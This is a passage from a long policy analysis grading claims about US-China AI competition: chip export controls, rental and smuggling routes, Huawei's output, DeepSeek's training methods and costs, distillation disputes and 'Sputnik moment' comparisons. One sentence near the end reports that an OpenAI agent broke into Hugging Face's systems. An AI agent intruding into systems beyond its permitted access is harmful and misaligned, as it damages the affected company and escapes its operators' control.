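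Since the summer of 2025, part of China's chip shortage has come from its own policy of refusing imported chips, which complicates the test of the resource claim. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, published by ETO, a CSET project that tracks technology, followed the Chinese debate. Many participants thought imported chips were useful but unsafe to build on, because Washington could cut off the supply again at any time. That concern was reasonable after the H20 reversals.

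### Renting what nobody may ship

Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing time is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a law firm's note on a bill to change this. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips rented in Malaysia or Japan, even if nobody could legally ship the same chips to China.

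Chinese companies rented computing power openly and on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers had signed contracts for five to seven years. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute.

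The House of Representatives passed its bill in January 2026, but a regulation closed the gap first. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. (It uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.) Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to a Chinese-owned company. The rule also covers compute supplied to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

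"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 TPP, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 newer chips would exceed it many times over. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. Chinese chip designers will also find it harder to use foreign factories.

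BIS issued the rule, but its press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026).

Under one exemption, companies need no licence to supply compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. Lee's case for data was strongest for these systems.

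### Smuggled chips and missing chips

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. One of the six is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American officials had been investigating since 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that this is not an allegation that a diversion took place. Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

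The suspicion rests largely on about 50,000 Nvidia processors whose whereabouts are still not public. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, while Nvidia had located about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Those chips matter a lot to estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures the total in H100-equivalents, which means the number of H100s with the same processing power. Its analysts made the estimate twice:

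- From the export side, they added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They made deductions for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled up for cases that nobody had caught. They assumed that about a quarter comes to light, a figure they took partly from research on tax evasion. The median was about 530,000.
- From the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each dealer sells, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a dealer. The median was about 700,000.

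The blended estimate is that 660,000 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

The starting figure is uncertain. Almost 90 percent of it comes from Megaspeed's missing chips and a case at the server maker Supermicro, where prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Both were still allegations when Epoch AI published. CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk reached broadly similar totals, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

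This evidence excludes rented chips, but it suggests that the controls did more to raise the price of American chips in China than to keep them out.

### What Huawei can make

If China could make enough good chips of its own, the controls would hardly matter. Huawei is the best test, since it is China's leading designer of AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are on average almost seven times as powerful. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The newest Ascend has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

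Memory limits Huawei more than factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Ascend processors need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of what SMIC's advanced lines could process by the end of 2025. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for the 2026 chips would come from.

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Model | Memory |
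|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 950PR | Slower and more plentiful, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | 910C | Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of Huawei's chips for the year depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile had also included processors. Engineers who took apart the 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found silicon from TSMC inside. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

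Huawei partly makes up for this in two ways. It designed the 950PR for processing the user's request, the part of a model's work that needs the least memory speed, and keeps the better memory for chips that generate the answer. It also connects 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though less than a third of the arithmetic. A Chinese company with plenty of money and electricity can do useful work with such chips, but it can't buy enough of them.

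### How large is the compute gap?

Estimates of how much compute China has are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two, one made by adding up the supply and the other by working backwards from what Chinese AI companies appear to need. The two analysts compared notes only at the end, and both had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand-side analyst admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. They trust the figure only to within a factor of ten.

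Published ratios between the two countries differ even more, mostly because they compare different things. The most useful ones for judging policy come from *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can access, including what they rent abroad. In its first scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese customers rent from the big American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

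| Comparison | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 25 times |
| The two countries' compute, 2026 (IFP) | From 31 times to under 4, depending on American chip sales |
| US compute against all that Chinese firms can reach, 2027 (Rhodium Group) | 6 to 7 times under present or looser policy, 12 under strict enforcement |
| The same in 2030, looser policy | 5 times, or 3 if Chinese chip production succeeds |
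| The same in 2030, strict enforcement | 17 times, or 5 if Chinese chip production succeeds |

The 31 in the table is the highest projection in IFP's argument against sales of a newer Nvidia chip. Rhodium Group's figures imply that strict enforcement would cut the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 by about half.

If the American total for 2030 is set at 100 in every case, Chinese firms can reach 20 under looser policy, or 33 if domestic production succeeds. Under strict enforcement they can reach 6, or 20 if it succeeds. Successful domestic production and access to American chips would therefore each add about 14 to the Chinese total, with or without the other. This arithmetic is rough because the published ratios are rounded and the American total might differ between scenarios. Still, it shows that Rhodium Group's range is so wide because nearly everything depends on Chinese factories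 once Washington has shut the other routes.

Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two scenarios most likely. Fear of Chinese retaliation and quarrels in the White House make it hard for Washington to commit to either.

### The effect on chips

The answer to "did the controls work?" depends on whether one looks at chips or at models.

The export controls restricted China's chip supply enough to hurt it. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calculated that if China bought as many H200s as the American cap allows, its total processing power would rise by more than 250 percent over the level projected for 2026. Even if that figure is somewhat too high, it shows how far Chinese supply falls short.

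People inside the industry describe the same shortage. A writer who toured several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, reported in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that a lack of compute was holding them back. The article quotes an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

The controls caused only part of China's chip scarcity. China already lagged in chipmaking before 2019, and Beijing's import restrictions added to the scarcity. But without the controls, Chinese companies would very probably have bought Nvidia's best chips by the hundred thousand, as American companies did.

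### The effect on models

The effect on models is much harder to see. Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the American frontier, around half the lag that a shortage on this scale would suggest. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace of the early 2020s, a country with a sixth of the compute would be log 6 / log 4, or about 1.3 years, behind.

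National totals are only a rough guide to the resources used for one model, so the calculation shouldn't carry much weight. American companies also use a large share of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers can concentrate scarce chips on a few models, learn from American research, and train on the outputs of American models. Better methods also make up some of the difference. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards work on compressing models and running them efficiently.

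A fair test would compare China's progress with what it would have been had China been free to buy chips, which no one can observe. Without that comparison, a six-month lag could mean that the controls kept China from catching up, or that China would have trailed by six months anyway. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rule. That gave every AI company in China a new reason to build language models, regardless of its chip supply.

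Jin and colleagues tried to get around this problem with data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects to work on them, before and after major American policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States, and the difference was greatest around the chip controls. This is decent evidence that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but the data don't measure whether that improved the best Chinese models.

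### Delay or a push towards self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls argue that delaying China's progress is enough, so long as the United States has more compute during the years that matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even under a very generous forecast of its production, Huawei would have 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Rising demand for compute also makes the shortage worse over time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that the controls were always more about AI than about chips, and that a thriving Chinese chip industry ten years from now wouldn't prove they had failed.

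The most direct evidence for this side is Moonshot's warning, after the November rule, that losing all its foreign computing would at least double the time it needs for a major model. Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate its difficulties, but it also has a reason to play them down, because it needs to reassure investors.

Critics reply that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes panic in China after the 2022 ban, then a burst of innovation out of necessity, until avoiding Nvidia became a rational choice for Chinese developers rather than a patriotic one. Huawei, which had to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers before the controls, can now sell every chip it makes. Using older machines, SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and is trying out a 5-nanometre process. Chinese developers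 will also still have their compute-saving methods when they get more chips.

Critics are partly right that the controls encouraged Chinese self-reliance and efficient methods, but they often overstate the case. Self-reliance was already a national priority in China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, before the controls. They may have sped it up, though nobody has shown by how much. The best Chinese chips are still about four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. Efficient methods don't give China a lasting advantage either, because Chinese companies publish many of theirs, and a competitor with six times the compute can use them too.

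Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, makes a related argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. This might have worked in 2021, but by 2026 the Chinese government was turning away chips that the United States was willing to sell, so offering them was no longer enough to keep China dependent. Rentals support Huang's argument better, because the Chinese government let companies sign long contracts to use American chips abroad.

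Both camps include companies with a lot of money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and the H20 shows how much the Chinese market was worth to it. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls, competes with Chinese developers and buys enormous amounts of compute, so it benefits if they get fewer chips. It argues that AI may soon improve itself and that the United States has a limited time to use its lead. It also wants to limit the speed of American development, but thinks the country can do so only if China slows down too. Hugging Face benefits from Chinese open-weight models, which bring many developers to its site. The production figures are safer to rely on than any of these companies' forecasts.

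On that evidence, the controls made compute scarce in China and probably put Chinese models further behind American ones, perhaps by a few months. Gaps in the controls kept them from having a larger effect, and nobody yet knows what the November 2026 rule will change.

### Grading the resource claim

The test set earlier for this claim is which shortage best explains the gap between the two countries. Chinese developers complain about a lack of chips, and hardly anyone blames a lack of data.

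| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Data decides the contest (Lee, Webb) | Failed |
| Brain power matters more than computing power (Allison and Schmidt) | Failed |
| AI has no equivalent of fissile material to restrict (Schmidt, 2017) | Failed |
| Leading AI needs specialised chips that China can't make without foreign machines (Khan) | Held |
| Chips decide the contest (the strong reading of CSET) | Held in part |
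| State-of-the-art factories are nearly impossible for China without foreign machines (Khan and Flynn) | Held in part |
| Chinese factories fall back to 90 nanometres (Khan) | Not gradeable |
| China won't build a competitive lithography industry within a decade (Khan) | Unresolved |

Lee's argument failed because AI researchers still had major discoveries to make. Language models learn mostly from text that companies in either country can collect, and records of WeChat purchases add little to it. He may still have been right about recommender systems, but the contest turned out not to be about them.

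Allison and Schmidt were closer to right about brain power than their grade suggests. Chinese researchers got within about half a year of the frontier with a fraction of the chips, which suggests that brain power matters a great deal. But China has plenty of talent, so its progress was limited more by computing power.

The chip claim doesn't earn a full "held" because China is only a short time behind the US. Chips are the best single explanation for that lag, but a sixfold US advantage in compute hasn't settled who wins.

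Khan's more specific forecasts assumed that all three toolmaking countries would refuse to sell. These countries withheld their most advanced machines, but Chinese factories kept buying many older ones, so the forecast of a fall to 90 nanometres was never tested. Khan and Flynn get partial credit because China still has no state-of-the-art factory, even though it lost access to only some of the machines. Khan's lithography forecast, which runs to 2029, will probably prove right, since Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese machines until after 2030.

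## Testing the shock claim: DeepSeek and other "Sputnik moments"

The chip controls of October 2022 were the largest change in US policy towards Chinese AI, and no single dramatic event came just before them. Kai-Fu Lee, Schmidt and Allison had expected a "Sputnik moment" to make governments change course. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within a week American commentators were calling it a Sputnik moment.

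### What the United States did after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, an aluminium ball 22 inches across that did little except transmit a radio signal. A month later it launched a satellite six times as heavy, carrying a dog. The American response took about a year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 November 1957 | President Eisenhower announces a special assistant for science and technology |
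| 7 February 1958 | The Defense Department gets the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law that creates NASA |
| 2 September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, which funds schools and universities |
| 1 October 1958 | NASA opens with 8,240 staff and about $340 million |

Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's budget for 1959 to $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before.

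Less of this was new than it looks. According to NASA, 8,000 of its first 8,240 employees came from an existing aviation research agency. The United States had announced its own satellite project in 1955. Before the education law, the Senate had passed school funding bills in each of the previous three Congresses, but all of them died in the House. According to the US Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*, committee clerk Stewart McClure wrote to his chairman on the day Sputnik first orbited. He suggested that they might get the education bill through if they called it a defence bill.

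The government wasn't very frightened. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that autumn that nobody had sped up the American rocket programmes since Sputnik, because there was no need. Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes public "hysteria" but also "an illusion of a technological gap". The pollster Samuel Lubell looked for panic among ordinary Americans and found none, so the alarm may have been mostly among politicians and journalists.

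A shock can therefore change policy even when people misjudge the danger, and much of its effect comes from helping old proposals overcome opposition. Requiring a "Sputnik moment" to produce entirely new ideas would be too strict. A fairer test has three parts. First, the event has to surprise people. Second, within about a year, a government has to spend money, pass laws or create agencies beyond what it had planned. Third, there has to be evidence connecting the two, such as officials citing the event or a stalled proposal suddenly passing. A measure the government was already drafting counts only if the shock expanded it or sped it up.

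### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

Kai-Fu Lee traced China's shock to AlphaGo, writing that the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight after the program beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

The later match, against Ke Jie in May 2017, can't have caused the State Council's plan. On 11 March, more than ten weeks earlier, the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters that Beijing was drafting a national AI plan and setting up a special fund (South China Morning Post, *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan*, 2017). At a briefing by the State Council Information Office (2017), the vice-minister Li Meng said that a group of senior scientists and engineers had proposed a major AI programme even earlier, in July 2016. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and ordered the plan.

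The evidence is better for the match against Lee Sedol, four months before the scientists' proposal. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Chinese scientists also used the match to argue for more support. A 2016 policy proposal in a Chinese science journal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (roughly, "Suggestions for developing China's AI technology and industry"), opens with AlphaGo's 4–1 win. Pan Yunhe's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, from December 2016, cites the same win as a reason for higher expectations of AI.

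But AI was on the Chinese government's agenda before AlphaGo's first match against a famous player. The 2016 policy proposal cites state plans from 2015 that already covered AI. In May 2016 four government bodies issued a three-year AI programme, with platforms and breakthroughs in core technology due by 2018 (China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016)). The programme came out ten weeks after the match, but it was part of an initiative from the year before, so officials had probably started work on it before the match.

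In July 2016 Beijing announced 15 national science "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding. AI was not among them, and officials added it only in February 2017. The omission would be odd if the match had stunned the leadership in March 2016. The delay makes more sense if scientists and officials used the excitement to push a proposal through, much as McClure did with the education bill.

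At least one ministry had a reason to do so. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and that the plan would help keep it relevant. They also called the plan "not a moonshot". A moonshot has one clear goal, while the Chinese plan was a long wish list, with some items included to keep rival departments happy.

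AlphaGo therefore passes the test in part. It surprised people, the decision to write a national plan followed within months, and people close to the plan credited the match. However, it sped up and enlarged an effort that was already under way. The same could be said of Sputnik, but by October 1958, a year after the launch, the United States had new laws and a working space agency, while China had only a draft plan a year after the match.

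### How DeepSeek's models work

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both models are open-weight.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Most layers contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. The model can store information in all 671 billion parameters while doing about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would require. Other companies had already built models like this, but DeepSeek used more and smaller experts than most.

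Its second saving concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. As a model writes, it stores data on every earlier token, and in a long conversation this data fills up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's engineers trained the model to compress the data heavily and expand it when needed. In their paper on the previous version, V2, they reported that this and related changes shrank the stored data by 93 percent compared with DeepSeek's older 67-billion-parameter model.

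DeepSeek also worked around the H800's slow links. V3's experts are spread over many machines, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and scheduled the traffic so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones.

R1's contribution was a way to train a model to reason. DeepSeek gave the V3 base model problems in maths and programming whose answers a simple program could check. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and the training then made it more likely to produce attempts like the ones that beat the group's average. The strength of the adjustment for an attempt with reward *r* is

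(*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Neither a person nor a second large model has to grade the answers.

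This method raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, on a 2024 American school maths competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand readable examples.

OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning models work, but kept its method secret. DeepSeek later published a method that worked, which probably mattered more to other researchers than its model did.

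### What $5.6 million paid for

The figure that alarmed investors comes from DeepSeek's V3 paper. It is the chips' running time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Final training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

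The calculation is believable. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is an ordinary rate, roughly a third of what an H800 can do with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of what it can do with 8-bit ones. With the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek had for the job, this stage would have taken about two months.

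But the figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's own paper excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At the H100's launch price, 2,048 chips would cost about $70 million. The extra training for R1 isn't included either, though it cost only $294,000, according to a later article by DeepSeek in *Nature*.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker H800 and H20, and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. A few days earlier, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s it couldn't talk about. A large stock of chips is compatible with a cheap final training run, because a laboratory needs many chips for the experiments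 that help it choose that run.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that V3 was roughly on trend. The cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so he expected a model as good as the American ones of mid-2024 to cost three to four times less by then. He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a competitor, Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his comparison is still fairer than the popular one, which compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the total budgets of American companies.

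### 27 January 2025

V3's cost had been public for a month before investors reacted. The difference with R1 was its free app, which had reached the top of Apple's US download chart by 27 January. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting the company's value by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer.

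In July 2025, less than six months after the sell-off, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, because cheaper AI had not reduced the demand for chips. The investors who sold had been wrong to expect that it would.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in American technology companies, had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the crash. Donald Trump, in the second week of his second term, called it a wake-up call for American industry. Unlike officials in Washington after Sputnik, he also thought the rival's advance could be a good thing, because it could make AI cheaper.

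### What the two governments did next

Many policies from early 2025 look like responses to DeepSeek until one checks when they began.

| Measure | Date | Already under way before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration's worldwide limits on AI chip exports | 13 January 2025 | Yes, a week earlier |
| China's 60-billion-yuan national AI investment fund | 17 January 2025 | Yes, three days earlier |
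| Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for American data centres | 21 January 2025 | Yes |
| Trump's order for a national AI action plan | 23 January 2025 | Yes: he had promised to replace Biden's policy |
| Bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices | From late January 2025 | No |
| US licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Partly: Biden officials had considered it |
| US action plan's support for open-weight models | July 2025 | Partly: Biden officials had declined to restrict them |
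| China's "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy | August 2025 | Yes: the slogan dates from March 2024 |

The clearest American response to DeepSeek was to ban its app from official phones. The licence requirement for H20 chip exports had more effect, and DeepSeek made it easier to argue for, but the Commerce Department let sales resume after three months. In November 2025 Trump ordered a national effort to use AI in science and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. He cited a race for technological dominance in the order but did not mention DeepSeek, and the effort relied mostly on existing government laboratories. Congress did not create an agency like NASA or pass a law like the National Defense Education Act, as it had after Sputnik.

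Beijing reacted mostly with pride. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, and was among the leading Chinese businesspeople who met Xi Jinping in February. Local governments, hospitals and state companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models, and this surge in use may have made officials more confident in AI Plus. But Beijing was reacting to a Chinese success, and the shock claim is about countries that discover they are behind.

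### How DeepSeek kept up with fewer chips

One explanation for R1 is DeepSeek's efficient designs, and another is its early chip purchases. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before the controls, and DeepSeek got its H800s while they were still legal to sell to China. So R1 is weak evidence that export controls don't work. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the bans on advanced chips were.

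The third explanation is distillation, and the two governments disagree about it. A developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model on them. DeepSeek does this openly with its own models. It took six smaller models that other companies had released and trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, which made them much better at maths. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones.

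Within days of the market crash, OpenAI said it had signs that Chinese developers were distilling its models. In the *Nature* article and the exchange with its reviewers, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers, but conceded that the web pages in its training data contained many texts written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

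The US government then took up the complaint. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a private meeting in Chengdu in July at which Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, it was open to acting against actual theft but promised nothing specific.

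Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, some of which show how the method works. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because an expensive question has to be asked only once, and a team short of computing power can reuse the answer many times.

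A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three is neutral, and all spoke anonymously.

The documents support the two insiders better than the official. The projects Reuters describes mostly transfer particular skills to smaller models. They show that distillation is widespread, but they can't show that it produced China's best models. Distillation also can't replace computing power, since the student model still has to be trained, and it can't reproduce everything the teacher model does. R1-Zero also supports the insiders, because it learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, without a teacher's worked solutions,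 although its base model had picked up some AI-written text from the web.

The official's best argument is that China has steadily lagged by about half a year. A developer can distil only models it can already use, so a country that relied on distillation would follow closely and never lead, as China has done. But a country that learned from published research and released products would follow in the same way.

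If Chinese progress had slowed after the American companies tried to block distillation, that could have settled the question. But Washington tightened the rules on rented chips in the same autumn, so any slowdown in 2027 will have at least two possible causes. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs, a point both governments might accept.

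Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). This weakens the picture of one-way theft, though the two practices aren't equivalent, because the Chinese developers chose to publish their weights and OpenAI did not choose to have its models distilled.

### Kimi K3, a second "DeepSeek moment"

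Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, giving markets and politicians another chance to react. The model takes the mixture of experts further than V3 did, using 16 of 896 experts at a time, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Sparks $30B Valuation Race* (2026). Chipmakers' shares fell and bitcoin dropped below $63,000. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that an analyst at the trading firm IG put the fall in valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic at $314 billion. Neither company was publicly traded in July, so that figure reflects changed guesses, unlike Nvidia's loss in 2025, which came from actual trades. In Shanghai, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 percent.

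Investors had also learned from 2025. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, found renewed doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, but analysts expected demand for computing power to keep growing.

The political reaction was harsher than in 2025, when Trump had seen an upside. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had violated export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop the model. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reported that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had answered publicly by late July, and suggested that the administration might well restrict Chinese models. It opposed a ban, arguing that developers everywhere else would keep using the models and American researchers would be at a disadvantage. It cited Hugging Face, which had just used a Chinese open model to help defend itself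 when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

The September advisory on distillation and the November rule on rented chips both came after Kimi K3, and the advisory named Moonshot. Kimi K3 may have sped up both efforts, but it didn't start them. The House had already passed a bill against renting chips to Chinese companies in January, and Anthropic had made its distillation accusations in February.

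### Grading the shock claim

In November 2017, Schmidt thought the United States was living through a Sputnik moment and saw China's new plan as the reason for alarm. Within a year, the Pentagon had opened a joint AI centre, Congress had created the AI commission, and DARPA had promised $2 billion for AI research. The new institutions and funding were on a much smaller scale than those of 1958, and in 2021 the commission concluded that the country was unprepared.

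| Supposed shock | Who should have mobilised | Public effort within a year | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | China | Decision to write a national plan; AI becomes a megaproject | Held in part |
| AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | China | The plan, but officials were already drafting it | Failed |
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | United States | A Pentagon AI centre, a commission, research money | Held in part |
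| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | United States | App bans and a short-lived chip restriction | Failed |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | United States | An advisory and a chip rule, both with earlier roots | Unresolved until July 2027 |

The shock claim held in part. Shocks helped people who already had a plan, and the effect was greatest in China in 2016, when scientists had a proposal ready within four months. But a shock was not necessary, since the United States restricted chip sales to all of China in 2022 without one.

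The older writers also expected the wrong kind of event. Their model was Sputnik, the product of a state rocket programme, which frightened Americans because the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. R1 came from a company owned by a hedge fund manager, and it was free. In January 2025 American developers could download it, read how DeepSeek had trained it and start copying the method the same day, whereas American engineers in 1957 had no way to take Sputnik apart. R1 was therefore useful to many of the people who might have demanded a national effort in response.

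## Testing the arms-race and decisive-lead claims: what the two governments did

Webb, Allison and Schmidt, and the US AI commission all described AI as a contest between two states. Companies have done most of the competing, though, mainly for customers. To tell whether there was also an arms race, a grader has to look at what the two governments did and whether each was responding to the other.

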